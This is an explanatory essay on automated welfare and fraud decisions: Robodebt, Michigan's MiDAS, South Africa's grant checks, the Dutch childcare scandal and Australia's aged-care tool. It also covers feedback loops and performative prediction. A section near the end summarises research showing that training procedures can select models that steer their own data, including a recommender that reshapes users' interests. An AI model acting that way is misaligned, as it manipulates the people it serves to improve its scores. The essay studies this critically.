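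After the bad publicity of early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, began to examine the scheme. A DSS lawyer then wrote that DHS could rely on averaged income "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior DSS officials gave him the 2014 opinion and told him, falsely, that DHS had since changed the process by letting people correct the figures. The plan had always included that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's debts were accurate given the available information and that its business rules captured the legal requirements. Ministers cited his report for the next two years.

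Some claimants challenged their debts at a tribunal and won because averaging couldn't prove what they had earned. DHS recalculated those people's debts but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. In August 2018, an outside law firm told DSS in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS did not finalise the draft or act on it.

Two women's cases in the Federal Court led to the end of the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that averaged figures could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer declared. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It also settled the second case, and the court declared that averages alone were not enough to establish a debt.

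The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It decided not to refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

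### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off another A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action that November, and about A$112 million reached claimants in 2022. These payments mostly returned money the scheme had taken. Claimants then appealed against the settlement to get more compensation for the harm itself. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, worth a further A$475 million (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

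About 125,000 registered claimants will share this money (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). The parties proposed to make A$403.55 million of it available for the claims (Federal Court of Australia, 2025), or about A$3,200 each on average. The company that funded the litigation has since gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Claimants who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to those who want an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, almost twelve years after the online system's full launch.

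The total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Michigan: fraud findings from silence

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent claimants a questionnaire when the reports conflicted. The questionnaire included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work. Claimants who sued in 2015 also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings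 evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which is the same error Robodebt made over a longer period.

The consequences were harsher than in Australia. People had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, with interest, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. A fraud finding also implies that the person meant to deceive. MiDAS, which had no intentions of its own, inferred this intent from a mismatch in the records and an unanswered form.

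The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to the late summer of 2015. It first checked 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and 93% were wrong. In the fuller count, MiDAS had made 40,195 findings by itself, and 85% were wrong. Staff had been involved to some extent in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The fuller count thus included about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Having a person somewhere in the process gave claimants rather little protection. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, so this doesn't prove that their involvement caused the difference.

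The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. In October of that year, the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle the case.

### South Africa: money in the bank

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020, during the pandemic, for adults of working age with little or no income. It was worth R350 a month at first and later R370, about US$20, and more than 8 million people have received it in a typical month. The South African Social Security Agency takes applications online and rechecks every recipient each month. Its software searches for the applicant in other government records, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance, public payroll and student aid. It also checks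 with the banks, and the agency refuses the grant if more than R624 came into the person's account that month.

Like averaged income in Australia, the bank check is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters. Poor people's accounts often receive money that isn't income. Suppose a woman's brother lent her R700 to pay for a funeral. She would be no richer, but she would lose that month's grant. She could appeal, but the appeal tribunal checked the same databases again and didn't let applicants submit evidence. She would also have to appeal each month's refusal separately.

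The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them. It held that the online-only application, the broad definition of income, the reliance on bank and database checks, and the limits on appeals were unlawful and unconstitutional. It also ordered the government to plan increases to the grant and the income threshold. The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends a court's order until the courts have dealt with it, so the agency can keep using the checks in the meantime.

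### One wrong rule, copied to every case

All three offices applied a simple rule that was wrong for a large group of people. Someone familiar with claimants' lives could have predicted each error, because casual workers have uneven earnings, people who find jobs stop checking their unemployment accounts, and relatives lend each other money.

Once the software existed, applying the rule to one more person cost the office almost nothing. Contesting the result could take that person days and might require payslips from five years earlier. The benefit offices also counted an unanswered letter against the claimant, so in Australia and Michigan a letter to someone who owed nothing could still bring in money. The Commission concluded that some people undoubtedly paid debts they didn't owe because they couldn't show otherwise. An office that has to prove each debt has a reason to drop weak cases,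 since it loses time and money on them, but Robodebt largely removed that reason.

Appeals were a poor way to find the fault because an appeal normally tests only one case. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge to an automated decision can fail. People may not know the reason for the decision, may be unable to check that reason against evidence, may have nowhere to take their evidence, may face a reviewer with no clear standards, or may win and see nothing corrected. Robodebt's notices failed people at the first point, and South Africa's appeals failed them at the second by repeating the database check. The Australian tribunal corrected individual debts, but the software kept applying the rule to everyone else.

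Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about how the system had treated people won 93% of the time, while those who obtained none won 1 case in 11. Stewart acknowledges that people with strong cases may be better at getting evidence. A single researcher also coded all the cases. The figures fit Robodebt, where claimants had to supply the proof even though DHS held the explanation.

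Checking that the software follows its rules doesn't help either if the rules are wrong. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules and was satisfied that they produced accurate debts "based on the available information". The waitress's $3,575 debt is accurate in that sense, because the arithmetic is correct even though the information that would clear her is missing.

### Was Robodebt a failure of technology?

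Paul Henman, who researches social policy and digital government at the University of Queensland, argues that Robodebt was not a failure of technology, because people chose it. A lot of evidence supports him. Officials chose averaging, put the burden of proof on claimants and left out the telephone number. They continued even after their own lawyers, a tribunal and an outside firm had told them that the debts had no legal basis. Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decision-making. One is for a consistent legal framework, with published rules and a clear route to review, and the other is for a body to audit such systems. Most of the rest concern legal advice, Cabinet papers, oversight and the treatment of claimants. Even Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, conclude that the best protection is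 a strong institutional culture of ethics and accountability.

Some of the technology did fail, so the objection goes slightly too far if taken literally. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Nobody chose these faults, but people were still responsible for them, because DHS had rushed the launch and postponed user testing until the following year.

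Robodebt allows a rough estimate of how much of the harm would have happened with the same officials and no automation. In 2015, DHS ran a manual version in which staff still raised debts from employers' figures when people didn't respond. So the rule could produce false debts without the online system, and the wrong done to each person was attributable to the officials. But automation accounts for most of the speed and scale, since at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed about 43 years to get through the first 866,857 discrepancies.

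The low cost of automation was also one reason people chose the plan. The promised savings depended on having almost no staff involved, and Cabinet probably would not have approved the same plan with thousands of extra compliance officers in the budget.

Finally, automation removed the step at which an official was most likely to notice the error. A compliance officer who asked the restaurant for its pay records would have seen that the waitress stopped working in the thirteenth fortnight. When the online system failed, DHS had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but this didn't restore the check, and the averaging continued for years.

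Henman's point also complicates the reassuring argument about software without goals. Its defenders can agree with him and say that the software was harmless and all the danger came from people, but their argument also relies on people to find and correct the software's mistakes. DSS lawyers found Robodebt's central mistake before the system was built, but correcting it took five years because officials, not the software, concealed the problem and the government had savings to protect. Mistakes can be hard to correct even without deception. South Africa published its rule in regulations, and applicants still had to go to the High Court to challenge it.

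Errors made by uniform software are easier to reverse once a government decides to do so, because the same rule produced them all. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt based on it and refund about 381,000 people without each of them having to win an appeal. If hundreds of compliance officers had misjudged cases in different ways, there would have been no single rule to search for, and many of those people would probably never have got their money back.

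## Risk scores that change what they predict

Robodebt's mistake was in a rule that people had written. A learned score has no such rule to inspect, and it can do damage even when the programmers made no errors and the model fits its data closely. This happens partly because the data measure something other than what the office cares about, and partly because the office acts on the score, and its actions change the people and records that the next score is learned from.

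### Records in place of facts

A fraud score learns from investigators' marks, which are only a proxy for fraud. Frauds that nobody investigated are recorded as honest claims, and an honest claimant is recorded as a fraud if an investigator misjudged them or a faulty rule like Robodebt's charged them with a debt. More training doesn't correct these errors, because the training objective only measures agreement with the marks.

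Police software has the same problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, examined PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities used to decide where to send patrols. Its only inputs were past incidents that residents reported or officers discovered. It therefore predicted the location of the next recorded incident, which may not be where the next crime would happen.

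"Proxy" can also refer to an input. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the word for a neutral-looking feature, such as a postcode, that correlates with nationality or ethnicity. Such features can lead a model to treat people of one origin differently even if it isn't given their nationality. In the best-known European case, the office included nationality as an input.

### The Dutch childcare benefit model

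The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of formal childcare, separate from the child benefit described earlier. About 583,000 households receive it, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. In 2013 the tax office introduced a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model was self-learning, so it adjusted to new cases without anyone rewriting it. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

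An application can be inaccurate without being fraudulent, for example because a parent guessed next year's childcare hours wrongly. The tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. As the office and the courts then read the law, a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Many families fell deep into debt.

DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. In May 2018 the tax office also still held second-nationality records for 1.4 million people that it should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It later removed nationality from the model and deleted the dual-nationality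 records.

The model selected people of foreign descent more often than people of Dutch descent, with an odds ratio of 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. If the model selected 1 in 100 applicants of Dutch descent, these ratios would mean it selected about 8 in 100 of foreign descent in 2014 and between 5 and 6 in 2018. The ratios alone don't separate the effect of the citizenship field from that of other inputs that correlate with descent.

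Selection by CAF, an anti-fraud team of officials, was more lopsided than selection by the model, with an odds ratio of 16.10 in 2014. Amnesty International's Q&A *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. That seems fair, because officials used the score to help decide whom to investigate, but the legal rule on repayment determined how much those families lost.

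The tax office also kept a blacklist of potential fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefits, according to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database. An earlier suspicion thus counted as evidence for a new one. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over the nationality data in 2021. It fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million over the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). By then the scandal had brought down the Dutch government.

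A year before the government fell, a court had ruled against another Dutch fraud-detection system, SyRI. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. The tax office, municipalities and other public bodies chose risk indicators and sent their data to a central bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, merged the files and compared them with the indicators. It then restored the names in suspicious cases and passed those cases to the social affairs ministry for further analysis. One published indicator treated having several garages and having owned several vehicles as a sign of hidden assets, but someone who repairs old cars could also match it.

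In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from the judges, so nobody could check whether a suspicion was justified. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of their income or immigration background. It found no sign that SyRI used machine learning to build its profiles, although the law allowed it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment has limited immediate effects because it depends so much on the facts of the case.

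In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority questioned whether many of the tax office's current algorithms comply with privacy law. The press reported that more than 50 of them were illegal, but the tax office considered this exaggerated, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

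The court also noted that the government had only used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. An office that looks for fraud only in poor neighbourhoods will find it only there, and a model trained on the office's files will predict that fraud happens there.

### Audits that confirm themselves

Suppose a benefits office covers two districts, and 5% of claims in each are fraudulent. Its records show 12 frauds detected in the first district and 8 in the second. Chance could explain the difference. If inspectors had audited 200 claims in each district, they would have expected to find about 10 frauds in each, give or take 3.

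The office has 100 audits to allocate each year. If it divides them in proportion to past detections, the first district gets 60 and the second gets 40. On average, the inspectors find 3 frauds in the first and 2 in the second, which brings total detections to 15 and 10. The first district still has 60% of the detections, so it gets 60 audits again. The new data appear to justify the same split every year, and each year the inspectors bother 57 honest claimants in the first district and 38 in the second.

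If the office instead sends all its inspectors to the district with the most detections, the gap grows.

| Average total detections | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| After 2 years | 22 | 8 | 73% |
| After 5 years | 37 | 8 | 82% |

The mistake is to count detections without dividing by the number of audits. The code has no errors, and every detection is a real fraud. When the office sends 60 audits to the first district and 40 to the second, it can still discover that the hit rate is the same in both, because 3 out of 60 and 2 out of 40 are both 5%. Once it sends all 100 to the first district, it learns nothing about the second. A manager who checks the hit rate will see a steady 5% and no reason to worry.

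Ensign and colleagues analysed this process with an urn model. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in one area and a black ball for every recorded crime in another. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

If crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, not necessarily one half. The distribution of that value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With 12 red and 8 black, it is a beta distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In about 18% of runs, the second area ends up with more patrols. More data doesn't correct the early bias, because officers only collect new data where they were sent based on old data.

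If the crime rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. With rates of 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with 11%. A rough calculation suggests that with rates this close, this would take longer than any police force would last, unless the system also discarded old records, as PredPol does. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods whose estimated drug crime would justify giving the first 56.7% of patrols. With old records gradually dropping out, the urn sent nearly all patrols to the first neighbourhood within 1,000 days.

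Including crimes that residents report reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In simulations, PredPol's own algorithm was more erratic than the urn, with predictions that varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct rates.

Ensign and colleagues propose ignoring some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Dividing each area's discoveries by its share of visits has the same effect. For the benefits office, 3 frauds divided by 0.6 and 2 divided by 0.4 both equal 5, so the false gap disappears. The remedy needs some visits to both areas. It also relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may not work if they search one neighbourhood harder than another.

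Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in the childcare model. Equinet's odds ratios fell between 2014 and 2018, which is compatible with a loop that maintained an existing gap, like the 60 and 40 audits, but doesn't show a gap that kept growing.

### When retraining settles down

In the audit example, the office changes only what it sees, because the fraud rate stays at 5%. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to applicants who seem likely to default. The higher payments make them more likely to default.

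Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model faces a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the population depend on the model. They write θ for the numbers inside the model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ\* = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ), where the cases Z come from D(θ\*)

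Retraining a stable model on its own data simply gives back the same model.

An invented loan example follows one of their formulas. Two groups of applicants are the same size, and without scores, 70% of one and 30% of the other would default. The bank charges more interest when the score is higher. Every 10 points that a score is above 50% raises the real default rate by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2. The bank's first model learns from old loans and predicts 70% for the riskier group. The bank charges that group more, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the model predicts 75% and 75% default. The prediction is now exactly right, partly because the bank has pushed another 5% of the group into default.

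Retraining doesn't always settle like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β, where the three terms are:

- **ε, the sensitivity**, limits how much the population reacts to the model. If two models' numbers differ by a distance *d*, the populations they produce differ by at most ε × *d*. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between populations by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
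- **β, the smoothness**, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model's numbers or the data change.
- **γ, the strong convexity**, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. In a steep bowl, a small change in the data moves the lowest point only a little.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. In the loan example the factor is 0.2, so the distance to the stable model shrinks from 5 points to 1 after one round and 0.2 after two.

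If people react too strongly to a model, retraining can cycle indefinitely. Suppose an office inspects an industry only when its model predicts fraud there, and fraud stops whenever inspectors arrive. When the model predicts fraud, inspectors come and the new records show none. The retrained model then predicts no fraud, so the inspectors leave and fraud returns. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if the loss lacks either smoothness or strong convexity. In practice, an office rarely knows ε, since it would have to know how people would react to models it hasn't used. Later work has adapted the theory to other kinds of models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), for example, treats the population as depending on a network's predictions rather than on its parameters.

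A stable model doesn't always have the lowest error. In the loan example, the bank could reduce its average squared error by predicting 83.3% for the riskier group, even though only 76.7% would then default, nearly 7 points fewer than predicted. The exaggerated scores would push the riskier group further towards default and the safer group further away from it, making both easier to predict. The average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error after counting its own effects. The term refers only to prediction error, which the bank would reduce here by causing more defaults in the riskier group.

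Ordinary retraining doesn't find this exaggerated model, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change it. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under suitable conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

An office can't tell from a model's stability or optimality whether it should use the model at all. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the original framework doesn't cover the case in which nobody deploys a model. The framework therefore can't measure the effect of deployment, which a claimant or patient would care about most.

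*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical but medically realistic example of how an accurate model can lead to harmful decisions. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help.

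Suppose the two groups are the same size and six-month survival is as follows.

| Six-month survival (invented figures) | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |

Doctors often judge such models by the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because one group of patients is dying more often, which makes survival easier to predict. If the hospital retrained the model, the model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital would continue to harm these patients by withholding treatment, and further retraining would not change the prediction.

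Calibration, another common measure, gives a little more warning. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The original model was calibrated on the old data, but only half as many patients with fast-growing tumours now survive as it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Even a useful model can therefore lose calibration, so the loss may be a sign that the model changed outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the change was good.

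An office can also mistake a useful score for a bad one. For example, it might use a score to find families who are likely to fall behind with the rent, and then help them. If the help works, many of those families pay on time and the score looks less accurate. An office that judged the score by its accuracy might then drop it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving the model to some doctors and not others, then comparing how their patients fare. Benefits offices could run the same kind of trial by randomising branches. The mathematical results cover a deliberately simple case, with a yes-or-no feature, a fixed threshold and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. They show that high accuracy in a deployed system isn't enough to tell whether it is helping, but they don't show how often harmful models of this kind are in use.

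### Training that favours steering

In the cases so far, the model influences its data by accident, and ordinary training doesn't exploit that influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike asked when training starts to exploit it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a learning system doesn't respond to it. For example, a system trained to predict clicks could improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. Whether it learns to do this may depend on the training procedure, even if the measure of success stays the same.

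Researchers built small tests in which a model could do better by changing what it would face next. In one, the model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so guessing zero for both minimizes its expected error in the current round. But if its guess for the first number is above 0.5, the second stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number. If the second number would otherwise vary a lot, making that guess lowers the model's total error across rounds.

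Standard training passed the test. It adjusts the guesses to lower the current error, which pulls both towards zero, and gives no credit for an easier round later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that works as follows:

1. It trains many copies of a model side by side.
2. At regular intervals, it measures how well each copy is doing.
3. It replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of copies from the best fifth.
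4. It makes random changes to training settings such as the learning rate, and training continues.

A copy whose guess drifts above 0.5 by chance gets an easier task, scores well and replaces others. Large populations trained this way often failed the test, although nobody had changed the measure of success or programmed the procedure to select for influence. Shorter intervals also made failure more likely.

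In another test, a program repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to count only the current reward, so it should have defected. With population-based training, it often cooperated, giving up current reward to improve its later situation. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes did the same without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A program that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it associates cooperation with the good rewards that follow. Avoiding population-based training therefore may not prevent this behavior.

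They also simulated a news service in which showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra change in interests appeared only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker models couldn't become more accurate by changing users' interests.

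Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the copies between separate environments, so that if one copy made its environment easier, the next copy would benefit instead. This brought steering close to normal levels in the small tests, with some exceptions, but it didn't work in the news simulation. Researchers have since proposed other designs to block such incentives.

These are toy environments, and Krueger and colleagues designed them to make steering possible. The results show that a training procedure can select for influence, but not that any deployed system has learned to exert it. More recent theory suggests that checking a system's accuracy would be a poor way to find out whether it has. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape their data and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish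 from the real outcomes.

A benefits office could make the same kind of selection by hand. Suppose it tests ten versions of a fraud score in ten regions and, after a year, adopts the one whose flags investigators confirm most often. In one region, officials suspend payments as soon as the score flags a family. Some of those families then can't pay their childcare bills, and investigators record the arrears as irregularities. That version would have a high hit rate, and the office could adopt it for that reason, although it is still only a tool. To rule this out, the office would have to compare how families fared in each region, including families the score never flagged.

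## What is lost when software replaces officials

Robodebt's false debts and the Dutch fraud flags did terrible damage to individual households, but a government that admits the fault can repay much of the money. Replacing officials with software might also do a different kind of harm, by removing people who would have stopped abuses that nobody has yet attempted. An official can notice that a case doesn't fit the rule or refuse an order, but software does these things only if someone builds it to.

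### Noticing the odd case

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. His ideal official applies general rules "without regard for persons". He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. Citizens and businesses can then predict what the state will do. By this standard, the software that later decided Dutch student grants is close to a perfect official, and the student who arrived by car would probably have fared better with it.

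Weber also mentions an image of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom. Jurists of his day angrily rejected it, and he suspected it annoyed them because it was partly accurate. But even a very impersonal official reads the file and may find something in it that the rule's drafters never expected, while a program processes only the fields its designers gave it.

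In Australia, a program kept leaving out this kind of judgment after Parliament had required it. Job seekers must complete certain activities to keep their income support. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider whether to cancel the payment even if someone had missed an activity without a reasonable excuse. Nobody coded that step, so the software kept cancelling payments automatically, and staff didn't make the required decision either. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, people wrongly assumed that the team drafting the law knew how the software worked. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* puts the number of people affected at 9,642. The department's quality checks missed the error. Outside lawyers found it in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department then took almost ten months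 to pause the cancellations.

### An aged-care tool that assessors can't override

Since November 2025, the Australian government has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it does not use machine learning. If assessors think the result is clinically wrong, they have no legal power to change it. They can still help write the support plan, but only within the limits set by the result, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

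The government decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the assessors' override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which the Department of Health and Aged Care released under freedom-of-information law, includes an internal email headed "Dot points on override" that an official sent 18 days before the launch. The department's defence, that money for aged care is limited and standard rules share it out consistently, is a serious one. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in mid-2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, and a generous assessor in one town would use up money that people elsewhere also need.

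The defence depends on the rules being roughly right, and there is little public evidence on whether they are. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a commentary in Hindustan Times, explains that experts estimated how much support each set of answers should lead to, but nobody has published a comparison of those estimates with the care people turned out to need. The tool also combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate. A mistake of one level gives a person about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year too much or too little.

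By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Some came from people whose health had got worse and whom the tool then placed at a lower level. Aged Care Guide gives the results for 541 requests:

| Outcome of review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
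| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or altered. The tool's overall error rate could be lower, because the people who ask for a review are those who think their result is wrong. It could also be higher, because some people with wrong results never ask, and 215 people who did ask gave up or withdrew for some other reason.

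The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not carried out the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. He called the tool a "technological black box", although it only applies written rules. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks earlier, but he wasn't yet sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as doubting that the department understands the legal framework it created.

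The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people got wrong results. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had covered earlier versions of the tool and the law. The case is therefore good evidence that officials lost a power, but weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

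A bill to restore the override has passed the Senate, but the government moved to shut down debate on it, Aged Care Insite reports. A Senate committee has since recommended changing the law immediately. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the reasons the programme isn't yet delivering what was promised. The government plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review is due to report in the first half of that year. The government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

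Senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool. Assessors can still notice an unusual case, but they can no longer change the result. The office also loses information, because designers learn where their rule fails when an assessor overrides a result and writes down why. Twenty similar overrides in a month would point to a fault long before an ombudsman could. Complaints could provide some of the same information, but the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of them.

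### Letting a computer form a "state of mind"

The aged-care algorithms apply rules already written down. A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would go further and allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", iTnews reported in July. The explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

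Many Australian statutes let an official act once they are "satisfied" of something. In *Pintarich* (2018), most of the judges on a federal appeal court held that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process. They found that a letter the tax office had generated from a template, which appeared to settle a man's tax debt, was not a decision because no official had made up their mind. A provision like the one in the disability bill, which mentions a computer's state of mind, would let an output replace the conclusion that an official would otherwise have had to reach.

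Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill would extend automation to cases that ordinarily rely on human judgment and would make the resulting decisions harder to review. New Zealand's government introduced its own benefits bill in May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes it, says the bill would allow any decision on benefits to be automated.

### Rule by Nobody

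If no official has made up their mind, a citizen who objects has nobody to persuade. The political theorist Hannah Arendt made a related complaint in *On Violence* (1970), before governments had much software. She described bureaucracy as an intricate system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible, and called it "rule by Nobody" and "a tyranny without a tyrant". She argued that by the traditional definition of tyranny, government that doesn't have to account for itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, since no one is left who could even be asked to answer for what happens.

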